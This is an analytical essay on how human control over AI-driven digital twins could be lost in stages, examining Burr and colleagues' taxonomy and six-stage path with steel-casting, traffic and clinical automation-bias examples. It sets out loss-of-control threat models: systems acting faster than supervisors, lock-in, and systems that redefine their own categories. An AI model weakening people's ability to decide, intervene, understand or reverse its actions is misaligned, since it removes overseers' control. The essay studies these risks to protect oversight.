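# How Human Control Could Be Lost Step by Step as AI Systems Gain Agency, Tighter Coupling and Ontological Autonomy

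## Background: digital twins, human control and the three scales

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, such as a bridge, a heart or a production line, that is continually updated with data from that system. Some digital twins only inform the people who run the system. Others send commands back to it, and artificial intelligence (AI) lets engineers have software choose more of those commands. In *Agentic Digital Twins*, Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026) classified the forms this can take and sketched a six-stage path along which people gradually lose control. They describe the path as one possible course that is undesirable but not inevitable.

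### A steel caster and its model

Continuous casting turns molten steel into solid billets. The level of steel in the mould has to stay almost constant, because even small fluctuations can cause surface cracks, slag inclusions or internal voids. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, a safety study of the process, describes how a plant uses a feedback loop to hold the level. A radioactive sensor measures the level in real time, and an industrial computer calculates a correction and adjusts the speed at which the machine withdraws the steel. The new speed changes the level, which the sensor then measures again. The computer bases each correction on the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing, a method called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control.

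Suppose the engineers add a model of the caster. The simplest is a mass balance:

dh/dt = q/A − v

Here h is the level, q the volume of steel flowing in per second, A the cross-section of the mould and v the withdrawal speed. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), who reviewed the manufacturing literature, call this a digital model if people enter the measurements by hand. They call it a digital shadow if data flow automatically from the caster to the model but not back, and a digital twin only if data flow automatically both ways. According to Spoor and Weber's summary of that review, 55 per cent of the research described concepts and 26 per cent described case studies, which means that much of what engineers wrote about twins at the time concerned plans rather than running plants.

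Other definitions are less strict about the return flow. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) makes two-way interaction central, but the accompanying release, *New Report Urges Multiagency Action to Support Potentially Transformative Digital Twins Research*, allows decisions to be fully automated, made by a human on the twin's recommendation, or somewhere in between. A shift supervisor who reads a forecast and turns a dial can therefore close the loop. Burr and colleagues use "digital twin" even more broadly to include systems with no automatic return flow, though they concede that "digital shadow" would often be more accurate.

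Every such model has an ontology, meaning the kinds of things, properties and relations it represents. The mass balance includes a mould, a level, an inflow and a speed, but not cracks or operator fatigue. A better estimate of q doesn't change this ontology, but adding a category such as "billet likely to crack" extends it.

A plant can also add an AI agent. Burr and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for systems that can set sub-goals, choose tools and take several steps towards an objective with limited supervision. The PID controller does none of this. An agent tasked with reducing cracks might run the twin at several speeds, compare the forecasts, search the maintenance records and then change the set point, the level that the controller maintains. Few plants work like that yet. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) reports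 that twins in the process and manufacturing industries have become semi-autonomous, but mostly through fixed rules or PID control.

### Representing and steering

Korenhof, Blok and Kloppenburg (2021) argued in *Steering Representations* that engineers' common description of digital twins as faithful copies leaves out much of what twins do. They found five recurring traits in the most-cited and most recent technical articles on the subject. A twin works in real time, has high fidelity and predicts, but it also prescribes and feeds back into its object, which a copy does not need to do.

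Korenhof and colleagues argue that nobody can optimise a field of corn without some idea of what good corn production is, whether that means more corn, tastier corn or yellower corn. Designers build that idea into the twin when they choose what to measure and which variables to include. The twin then carries a standard for the field, and feedback moves the field towards it. They call this a norm reversal, because the object is now judged by how well it matches the model, when it was supposed to be the other way round. They conclude that a digital twin is a steering technique, and that representation is one part of it.

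What designers can easily measure also influences where a twin steers. A pig's feed and growth are easier to record than its comfort, so a twin of the animal can make meat production more efficient while doing little for the pig's welfare. In another example, a dairy farmer manages milk production through a twin and visits the cows only occasionally, to check that the twin is still accurate. Both examples are thought experiments, and the rest of the evidence is a reading of definitions. This evidence establishes that steering is part of the concept of a digital twin, but only studying a given twin in deployment can show how strongly it steers.

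Philosophers call this distinction "direction of fit". Suppose the model gives a level of 80 centimetres and the sensor measures 75. If the engineers correct the model, the fit runs from model to world, meaning that the model has to match the steel. If 80 is the target and the machine slows the withdrawal until the level rises, the steel has to match the model. Even the plain PID loop contains both, since its measurement should match the mould and the mould should match its set point. Burr and colleagues place the start of the reversal at the point where software inside the twin begins to choose interventions. Korenhof and colleagues would place it earlier, when designers choose the target. The two positions are compatible, but the earlier date matters for control because a twin that only gives advice may already have somebody's target in it. Forecasts can also change behaviour without any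 target, as when a navigation app sends drivers round one traffic jam and into another, an effect known as performative prediction.

### What it takes to stay in control

According to *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012), a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. For the caster, these are the set point, the withdrawal drive, the mass balance and the sensor. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that when the controller is a person, the model is a mental one and operating procedures take the place of the algorithm.

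These conditions belong to an approach called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control and not only as failures of parts. In one of Leveson's examples, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the software treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the descent engines. The engines responded as commanded, but the software's model of the situation was wrong. Control can also fail because of delay. An actuator may respond late, the process may take time to react, and a sensor may sample only at intervals, so a correct command may arrive too late to help.

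STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, looks for commands that are missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow from operator to machine on a diagram means only that a channel exists, not that the machine will carry out the command.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to people supervising systems that contain AI. Several of the routes to failure it describes do not require the AI to rebel. The AI may act faster than its supervisors can respond, or an organisation may depend on it so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. Controls may also decay while nothing goes wrong, as staff grow complacent and their mental models fall out of date. The analysis deliberately covers a simple case,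 with human controllers above and a system containing AI below. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully addressed multiple AI agents, systems that modify their own architecture or systems with no single controller. Those features appear late on the six-stage path, so the method is better suited to the early stages than to the later ones, which sound more alarming.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define loss of control more sharply in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a study of a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. In published safety frameworks, they found a named authority that could expand a system's deployment but none that could scale it back. They acknowledge that one may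 exist inside the companies, but outsiders cannot check.

From these accounts human control can be divided into four parts, each of which allows a separate check at the steel plant:

- **Who decides.** Do people choose the set point and the withdrawal speed, or does software? Who can change the objective?
- **Whether anyone can intervene in time.** Can an operator stop the line before a bad command does damage, given the delays in the loop?
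- **Whether people understand the system.** Do the operators know what the model includes, what it leaves out and why it favours one speed over another?
- **Whether people can go back.** Could the plant return to an earlier arrangement, at what cost and how quickly?

Leveson's conditions relate to the first three parts. The fourth comes from the word "reverse" in Carlucci and colleagues' definition. It also appears in the International AI Safety Report, which, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, describes a loss of control with "no clear path to regaining control". The parts can fail separately. For example, an operator with a working stop button may not know when to press it, and a plant whose engineers understand every line of the software may no longer employ anyone who can run the caster by hand.

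### Three scales and 27 combinations

The taxonomy is the work of Christopher Burr (Alan Turing Institute), Mark Enzer (the engineering firm Mott MacDonald), Jason Shepherd (Fujitsu) and David Wagg (University of Sheffield and the Alan Turing Institute). They wanted to know which forms of agency digital twins can have now and which could emerge as developers embed AI in them. They also wanted to give engineers, philosophers and policymakers a common vocabulary, so that people could recognise a risky arrangement before it became entrenched.

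Burr and colleagues describe a digital twin by its position on three scales: agency (where decisions are made), coupling (how closely the model and the physical system are tied) and model evolution (what the model can change in itself). The examples below follow theirs.

| Scale | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | External (E) | A person or an AI outside the twin decides and uses it as a tool | A consultant queries a model of a patient's heart, then chooses a treatment |
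| Agency | Internal (I) | Software inside the twin decides and acts | A factory twin adjusts machine settings to raise output |
| Agency | Distributed (D) | Decisions arise from the interaction of several parts | Traffic software, city models and roads jointly produce a traffic pattern |
| Coupling | Loose (L) | Updates come periodically or on request | The heart model receives new data from time to time |
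| Coupling | Tight (T) | Data flow continuously both ways | A factory twin exchanges live data with the line |
| Coupling | Constitutive (C) | Model and physical system each partly define the other | A factory reorganises work around its twin's "productivity units" |
| Evolution | Static (S) | Structure and categories stay fixed in use | A navigation app applies fixed routing rules to live traffic |
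| Evolution | Adaptive (A) | Parameters change, categories do not | A factory model learns new process values from sensor data |
| Evolution | Reconstructive (R) | The model can change its own categories | A laboratory twin stops sorting materials by composition and sorts them by how they form |

Of the three scales, evolution is the easiest to see in the mass balance. A static model keeps the equation and its coefficients fixed. An adaptive model re-estimates the inflow q as conditions change. A reconstructive model could discard "level" and "speed" and describe casting in terms that no engineer supplied. A system that can do this without human direction has ontological autonomy.

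Constitutive coupling is harder to identify. It means that a change in one component alters what the other is, not just what it does. Steel melts at the same temperature whatever a model calls it, and Burr and colleagues accept that physical systems exist independently of anyone's representation of them. Their claim is about systems as technical objects, with particular measurable properties, targets and points of intervention. Practices of measurement and control do help create these. The claim is plausible for a factory's job descriptions and performance targets, but it provides no sharp test for when tight coupling has become constitutive.

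A configuration combines one level from each scale and is written as a triple in the order agency, coupling, evolution. The heart model is ⟨E, L, S⟩. A factory twin that learns from live data and adjusts the machines itself is ⟨I, T, A⟩. Three levels on each of three scales give 27 configurations, and an arrow between two triples marks a transition. Burr and colleagues name nine of the 27 and place six of those on their path. They do not expect every combination to be sensible. In ⟨I, L, R⟩, for instance, loose coupling would hamper an internal agent trying to use new categories. They also do not expect the scales to move independently in practice, since tighter coupling may spread agency across more components.

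San and colleagues offer a simpler, single scale, from level 0, a standalone model, to level 5, an autonomous twin. Weather models are at level 3 because they predict the weather but do not change it. Closed-loop insulin delivery, which regulates a patient's glucose automatically, is at level 5. The same device looks much less extreme on the three scales. With fixed dosing rules, it would be at most ⟨I, T, S⟩, because it is tightly coupled but cannot learn, let alone revise its categories. San and colleagues' levels measure how much a twin can do, so a device can reach level 5 while its makers still understand every rule in it.

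The insulin device also reveals an ambiguity in the agency scale. Burr and colleagues define internal agency by the presence of a software agent that makes autonomous decisions, but a fixed formula can also act on a body or a mould without anyone's approval, and without setting sub-goals. Many factories ran without second-by-second human control well before AI agents arrived. Telling external from internal agency therefore depends on whether the software selects among courses of action or carries out a rule that people fixed beforehand, as well as on whether a person is at the controls.

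## The six-stage path from tool to self-redefining system

Burr and colleagues join six of their named configurations into one sequence:

⟨E, L, S⟩ → ⟨E, T, A⟩ → ⟨I, T, A⟩ → ⟨D, T, A⟩ → ⟨I, C, A⟩ → ⟨D, C, R⟩

The six-stage example starts with a tool that people consult when they choose and ends with a network of systems that rewrite their own categories and one another's. Burr and colleagues say the first three stages exist now or are emerging, the next two are achievable with near-term technology, and the last is mostly theoretical.

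### The stages in a city's traffic

Burr and colleagues use traffic as the main worked example in the taxonomy, describing traffic systems at the Tool, Symbiotic and Governor stages. For the last stage, they imagine an entire city. The table's examples for the other two stages are inferences from the definitions. The column on what people can still do is also an inference, based on applying the four parts of human control (deciding, intervening in time, understanding and going back) to each configuration.

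| Stage | What changed | What people can still do | A city traffic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool ⟨E, L, S⟩ | Starting point | Accept or ignore each suggestion, inspect the fixed rules, stop using the tool | Drivers ask a navigation app for a route and decide whether to take it (published example) |
| Adaptive Monitor ⟨E, T, A⟩ | Data flow continuously both ways, and the model re-estimates its parameters | Make every decision, though with a model that changes while they use it | Control-room staff consult a live model that keeps relearning how queues form, then retime the signals themselves (illustration) |
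| Active Steering ⟨I, T, A⟩ | Software inside the twin decides and acts | Set the target, supervise, override, switch off | The model retimes the signals and learns from the queues that follow (illustration) |
| Symbiotic ⟨D, T, A⟩ | Decisions arise from several systems interacting | Change or stop single components, but not direct the joint result from one place | Traffic software, city models and roads produce a pattern that none of them chose (published example) |
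| Governor ⟨I, C, A⟩ | Decisions return to one software agent, and twin and city begin to define each other | Replace the objective or shut the system down in principle, with streets and habits already arranged around it | One system runs signals, tolls, lane directions and routes, and treats citizens as "mobility units" (published example) |
| Reconstructive Assemblage ⟨D, C, R⟩ | Several agents rewrite the categories, including each other's | Very little that they could rely on | The city reorganises itself around air flow, and later around memory (adapted from the published whole-city scenario) |

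Real traffic systems rarely match one row exactly. Google's Green Light program uses AI to suggest signal timing changes. In Boston it has no direct connection to the signals, and engineers read its suggestions on a dashboard, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. People decide, as they do with an Adaptive Monitor, but the coupling is so loose that the arrangement is closer to a Tool. Engineers in other cities have also been free to reject the program's suggestions. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that Seattle reversed one recommended change because it brought no net benefit. Engineers in Manchester often ignored the advice, in many cases because they had deliberately set the lights to favour buses. Vancouver can withdraw from its agreement at any time, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with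 Google's Green Light AI program*.

Other cities let software change the lights. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* describes systems that collect live traffic data, assess it and adjust the timings. London has run one such system, SCOOT, for more than 30 years, and TfL, the city's transport authority, also has a control centre that responds to incidents. Whether such a system counts as Active Steering depends on whether the model revises its own parameters, which no driver could observe. If it only applies fixed rules, it is at most ⟨I, T, S⟩, like the insulin device.

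Burr and colleagues see early signs of the Governor in Singapore's Electronic Road Pricing (ERP), because its tolls shape the flow of traffic. But officials keep more control over ERP than the comparison implies. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) reviews the rates every quarter, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates* (2026). The charges have also proved reversible. Drivers had paid nothing in the Orchard area since April 2020, according to LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026*. LTA then brought back a one-dollar weekday toll because speeds had stayed below the 20 to 30 kilometres per hour it considers optimal for such roads, according to its *Revised ERP Rates from 7 September 2026* (2026).

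That official range is the most Governor-like part of the scheme because it defines good traffic. Agency, however, remains outside the system. From January 2027, every Singapore-registered vehicle will need a satellite-based unit to use public roads, according to LTA's *Trial of New Road Signs and Markings under ERP 2* (2026). The road-pricing system could therefore become much more closely linked to traffic while officials continue to set the tolls.

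### Two notations for the forces behind a transition

A plain arrow shows what changes, but not why or how quickly. Burr and colleagues add two notations to supply this. The one they intend for policy discussions puts a pushing force and a resisting force on the arrow:

⟨E, L, S⟩ —(φ⁺/φ⁻)→ ⟨E, T, S⟩

φ⁺ stands for whatever speeds the move up, such as competition, investment or a crisis. φ⁻ stands for whatever slows it down, such as regulation, institutional inertia or old equipment. For the path's opening move, from Tool to Adaptive Monitor, they write efficiency⁺/cost⁻. Organisations want the gains from a live model that learns, and the expense of integrating it holds them back.

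Cybersecurity concerns sometimes keep a system from advancing along the six-stage path. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow* (2026) models large computing workflows that run across several facilities. The paper treats it as highly unlikely, given cybersecurity, that a digital twin could actually control the system, so it concentrates on a digital shadow, which stops short of the Active Steering stage.

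The other notation is for technical analysis. It treats a transition as the output of a function:

⟨E, T, A⟩ —T(τ, φ)→ ⟨I, T, A⟩

The T above the arrow is the transition function, not the T for tight coupling. τ is the technical difficulty that would remain whatever the social circumstances, and φ, without a plus or minus, is a set of institutional, regulatory and market conditions. The two are kept separate because either can prevent a transition. If τ is "infeasible", no amount of money or political will can bring the transition about, but even if τ is only "medium", a ban or a lack of buyers can still prevent it. Burr and colleagues rate the difficulty of the move to Active Steering as medium. They think social conditions favour it, citing advances in machine learning, available computing power and investment in AI.

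Neither notation lets anyone calculate a date or a probability, because T has no formula, τ takes verbal values such as "medium" and "hard", and each φ is a name for a set of circumstances. The split between technical and social is also hard to make in practice. A cybersecurity barrier, for instance, depends both on how well engineers can protect a control channel and on how much risk an institution will accept. The notations are more useful as a prompt for asking anyone who predicts a transition which forces would drive it, what stands in the way, and whether money could remove the obstacle.

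### Three thresholds

Burr and colleagues single out three changes as critical thresholds:

- **Internal agency**, between Adaptive Monitor and Active Steering. The system can now act without a person in between.
- **Constitutive coupling**, between Symbiotic and Governor. The twin begins to define what its target is.
- **Reconstruction**, between Governor and Reconstructive Assemblage. The system can revise its categories in ways that people may be unable to follow.

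Each step may be a point of no return, "not necessarily technologically, but practically and organisationally", because systems, practices and infrastructure reorganise around the new arrangement. Suppose a city lets software retime its traffic lights. In the first month, an engineer could restore the old timings in an afternoon. Ten years later, planners may have designed bus routes around the adaptive signals, and the people who knew how to write timing plans may have retired. The city could still switch the software off, but it might have to redesign the bus routes and train new people to write timing plans.

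Liu and David's *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) makes a distinction that supports this account of internal agency. Following earlier work by David and Bork, it separates a twin's ability to act from its liberty to act. A "human-supervised" twin can control the physical system but lacks permission to do so. Its owners could cross the threshold by granting that permission and cross back by withdrawing it, so whatever makes the return difficult must lie mostly in the organisation. A "human-actuated" twin cannot operate the machinery and issues work orders to people instead. People then carry out every action, but they have kept the decision only if they are free to refuse the order.

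With constitutive coupling, technical obstacles are harder to separate from organisational ones, because the organisation has changed too. Burr and colleagues' main worry here is performative lock-in, in which a system looks best by measures that it has itself established. They concede in a footnote that lock-in might amount to a form of optimal steering if the measures are sophisticated and can evolve. A city that cannot easily abandon a system may still be well served by it, although residents have lost some of their power to choose otherwise.

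The path includes neither of the two configurations given as examples of reconstruction. In the Worldbuilder, ⟨E, L, R⟩, an outside agent uses a system that can invent new categories, for instance to find unfamiliar patterns in climate data. Loose coupling gives people time to examine the results before they take effect. The Voyager, ⟨I, T, R⟩, also invents categories, but it acts on them itself and can do so before anyone has understood them. The laboratory twin, for example, re-sorts its materials and immediately designs experiments to suit the new classification. Reconstruction therefore threatens human control mainly when combined with internal or distributed agency and tight coupling.

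### How strong the claim is

Burr and colleagues consider the path avoidable because each transition needs particular technical developments, design decisions and social acceptance. They also sketch three alternative paths that avoid some of the risks. They describe the last stage, the Reconstructive Assemblage, as "perhaps best treated as science fiction" because of the philosophical, ethical, political, scientific and technological barriers to building one. They do not say this about the Voyager, a single, tightly coupled system with ontological autonomy, so a reader who dismisses the last stage still has to consider the Voyager.

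They also warn that the taxonomy could influence what it describes, since naming categories may affect which designs engineers notice. Numbering the stages adds a similar risk, because readers can mistake the list for a development plan.

The wording is less careful elsewhere. The overview describes the paper as an analysis of "inevitable technological pressures", and a later passage introduces the same sequence as what "a typical trajectory" might look like. The first phrase is defensible because pressure can be inevitable even when the outcome is not. The second would need evidence about how often real twins take this route, which the paper doesn't provide. The paper does establish that the stages can be described and that people might have reasons to move between some of them.

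### Problems in the construction

Three of the five transitions change two scales at once. Tool to Adaptive Monitor changes coupling and evolution, Symbiotic to Governor changes agency and coupling, and Governor to Reconstructive Assemblage changes agency and evolution. Burr and colleagues allow for such "compound transitions", but combining two changes leaves out intermediate stages where a system could stop. For example, a city could connect a live traffic model and keep its parameters fixed, ⟨E, T, S⟩, or retrain a model occasionally without a live connection, ⟨E, L, A⟩. The six-stage path omits both options, although they carry different risks.

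Getting from ⟨E, L, S⟩ to ⟨D, C, R⟩ by raising one scale one level at a time takes six moves, two on each scale, which can come in 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 different orders. The published path is not one of them, because it combines some moves and reverses another. It can fairly be defended as an example that was never meant as a law, but that means a city cannot use it to predict which configuration to expect next.

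The reversal is on the agency scale, which runs external, external, internal, distributed, internal, distributed across the six stages. Each level in San and colleagues' classification builds on the one before, whereas the Governor stage loses the distributed agency of the Symbiotic stage. The path is supposed to trace a loss of control, but in one respect the move to a Governor could restore some. In a Symbiotic traffic system, it is unclear whom to hold responsible or which component to switch off. A Governor is a single system with an objective that a city council could at least try to inspect, although the chance of going back is lower.

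Placing the Governor later therefore gives coupling more weight than agency. If each scale ran from 0 to 2, the Symbiotic stage (2 + 1 + 1) and the Governor (1 + 2 + 1) would both score 4. The levels are not really quantities, but the tie shows that the three scales alone do not determine the order. Active Steering, ⟨I, T, A⟩, differs from the Governor only in coupling. Without the Symbiotic stage, agency would never decrease from one stage to the next, and all three thresholds would remain.

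One plausible reason to keep this order is that officials may put a single system in charge when many traffic systems interfere with one another. But Burr and colleagues don't make this argument. They explain how one stage leads to another only as far as the Symbiotic stage, then turn to the thresholds. In their extended traffic example, they even describe distributed control as "a further evolution beyond the Governor". The order of these two stages is the weakest part of the sequence, though the case for worrying about either one does not depend on it.

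A smaller problem is that the formula shows forces on only the first two arrows, in a different notation each time, and leaves the last three unlabeled. A figure adds labels for driving factors, and according to the text, later transitions face higher technical barriers and often require a crisis or an institutional failure. All the labels are hypotheses, so adding the missing ones would make the path more complete but not better supported.

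A more consequential problem is how soon a Governor could exist. Burr and colleagues call it achievable with current technology, yet they list constitutive coupling among the changes whose technical difficulty is "hard" or "infeasible". They also rate the difficulty of a direct jump from Tool to Governor under crisis conditions as only "medium". These claims can be partly reconciled, since a project can be both achievable and hard, and "infeasible" may refer only to reconstruction. But it is odd that the jump from the most distant stage would be easier than the step from the adjacent one.

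The likely cause is that constitutive coupling has two meanings. In the discussion of technical difficulty, it requires infrastructure for continuous two-way data flows at scale, an engineering problem that sounds much like tight coupling on a larger network. In the definition, the twin and the physical system change what each other is. The closest existing case cited is algorithmic management, in which software measures and directs workers. A company can start treating its staff as sets of scores without any technical breakthrough. A citywide Governor may therefore be far off under the engineering meaning, while parts of it may already be operating in warehouses under the other. Any date for the fourth transition depends on which meaning is used.

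Burr and colleagues write that the AI capacity needed for Reconstruction "may not yet exist", but they add in a footnote that the Worldbuilder's capability is already possible with language models that control databases or knowledge graphs. Both statements can be true, because the footnote concerns a loosely coupled system, and changing the categories in a database is far easier than running a city on them.

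The external agent need not be human, which is the most serious problem for a path about human control. In Burr and colleagues' example of an Adaptive Monitor, an AI controller consults a factory twin. People could therefore have handed over the decisions before the system reached the internal-agency threshold. The threshold also depends on where someone draws the boundary of the twin. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) identifies two conventions in the literature, one that counts the AI's decision layer as part of the twin and one that leaves it outside. The same factory system could thus be classified as Active Steering under the first convention and as an Adaptive Monitor under the second.

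Burr and colleagues describe humans as having full control at the Tool stage, so "external" on this path can be read to mean a person. That reading fixes the start of the sequence but leaves a wide gap between a person deciding and software deciding. Researchers have long divided that gap into steps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses five, named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in when the agent fails or meets a high-risk decision. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Both could be supervising a system at the Active Steering stage of the six-stage path, though the approver has much more control.

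Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to ranking AI agents on a single ladder of autonomy. They note that a model can reason well but have no authority to act, while a weaker one can hold broad credentials. They instead use three independent dimensions: the authority people delegate to a system, how long its goals and permissions persist, and how directly its actions affect its environment. Burr and colleagues also use three scales rather than a single ladder, but the six-stage path turns them back into one by placing six combinations in a fixed order.

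The triples don't represent persistence. A traffic agent with permission to retime the lights for one evening's concert and another with standing permission to retime them every day could both be ⟨I, T, A⟩. The first agent's authority ends with the concert, but the second agent keeps its authority until somebody decides to remove it.

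## First step: a live connection and a model that learns

The system gains no authority to act when it moves from Tool to Adaptive Monitor (⟨E, L, S⟩ → ⟨E, T, A⟩). People still make every decision, but the model they consult now receives data continuously and re-estimates its parameters as it runs.

At the steel caster, the difference shows in how the model obtains q, the flow of steel into the mould. A static model uses a figure that an engineer entered. An adaptive model can rearrange the mass balance and calculate q from the level sensor and the withdrawal speed:

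q = A(v + dh/dt)

If the nozzle that feeds the mould slowly clogs, the static model keeps forecasting with the old inflow, while the adaptive model lowers its estimate as the inflow falls. Burr and colleagues use this learning to distinguish an Adaptive Monitor from a tool that only takes in live data. The live connection changes how much time people have, and because the model learns, an earlier test of it may no longer apply. Both features encourage people to rely on the model.

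### What a plant gains and what it pays

The main attraction is early warning. San and colleagues describe diagnostic twins that compare sensor readings with the model's predictions, separate ordinary variation from an abnormal trend, and narrow down the likely cause before a failure spreads. A maintenance crew can then replace a part during a planned stop instead of after a breakdown. Recalibrating the model also helps keep it reliable as the equipment ages.

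Medicine offers some direct evidence that live support improves human decisions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an AI assistant followed the conversation and kept an updated list of possible diagnoses on the screen, which the doctor could ignore. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6 per cent of assisted consultations and 62.3 per cent of the others, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Assisted consultations took about a tenth longer.

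The comparison somewhat favours the assistant because the unassisted doctors had no reference material. One author also has ties to the company that makes the product. Even so, the result illustrates the best case for this step, in which doctors make better decisions with the assistant and still make every decision themselves.

The Maven Smart System combines battlefield data and helps American officers identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. Industrial claims are often vaguer. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin AI*, write that Airbus monitors its A350 XWB aircraft in real time through digital twins, but they describe the resulting fuel savings only as "substantial".

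*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) examines a neural network that recommends how power-grid control rooms should prepare for the loss of a piece of equipment. Drawing on earlier research, it lists several drawbacks of such tools: breaks in data continuity, systems that don't share standards, lost productivity while staff fit a new tool into their routine, and extra workload. The paper's own trial had one participant, so it can't show how large these drawbacks are. But some of them clearly burden the operators, who are also expected to check the model.

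### Fast updates and slow people

Suppose a fault at the caster starts to ruin steel ten minutes after it begins. The operator needs one minute to notice a warning, two to judge it and one to respond, and the machine needs another minute to react. The operator can therefore prevent the damage only if the next update arrives within five minutes of the fault. The table compares two versions of the twin, using invented figures.

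| | Update every hour | Update every second |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait before the fault appears on the screen | 60 minutes | 1 second |
| Time from warning to effect | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Faults the operator can stop in time | 1 in 12 | All |
| New recommendations | One an hour | One every 30 seconds |
| Recommendations the operator can judge, at 2 minutes each | All | 1 in 4 |

With hourly updates, the operator can stop only the one in twelve faults that begin in the last five minutes before an update. The live connection therefore gives the operator much more control over faults. But it also produces advice four times as fast as the operator can judge it. The operator still makes every decision, but has to follow or ignore three out of four recommendations without examining them.

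A plant can avoid this by letting the model update every second but issue advice only when something looks wrong. The operator then spends most of the shift watching a screen on which nothing happens. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them, partly because the operators have to monitor it. In a passage quoted at length in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a later commentary, Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

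Bainbridge also noted that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone answering a sudden alarm has had no such preparation. If judging the warning takes 15 minutes instead of two, the whole response takes 18 minutes, which is too long to save the steel at any update rate.

Researchers later called this the out-of-the-loop problem: people who supervise automation lose track of the situation and respond late or badly when it fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left them to decide which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software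 moved the aircraft itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students whose software acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a moderate effect (d = 0.46), but resolved a similar share of them.

The highlighting software is the closer match to an Adaptive Monitor, so the result suggests that people stay more ready to intervene if they keep making the decisions. We can't tell how the highlighting itself affected readiness, because no group worked without automation during the test. High workload was a danger as well as boredom, since students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload rose above their own average. A live twin that fills the screen with data could do similar harm by raising the operator's workload.

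### When the model's errors become the operator's

A supervisor who consults a model once a day has to learn about the caster in other ways between consultations, but a live model gives them less reason to do so. Burr and colleagues write that people treat such a twin as a source of "authoritative knowledge (rightly or wrongly)". Any mistake in the twin then passes into the supervisor's own understanding of the plant.

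Early warning makes this harder to avoid. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which a panel gives operators the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounds. Such a warning is useful, but the earlier it comes, the less independent evidence operators are likely to have to check it against.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) explain in *Autonomy by Design* why experience with other machines doesn't prepare people to judge AI advice. A radiologist who sees a patient fail to hold their breath during an MRI scan knows that the image will be unreliable. AI advice usually comes without comparable signs of failure, so users have to rely on the system's general reputation when deciding whether to doubt a particular answer.

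Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on automated output. People either act on wrong advice or fail to act because the system raised no alert. Most recent experiments test the first form, many of them on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group received error-free advice and scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

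If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. But the trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may have arisen because participants lacked good advice, not because bad advice misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

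Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

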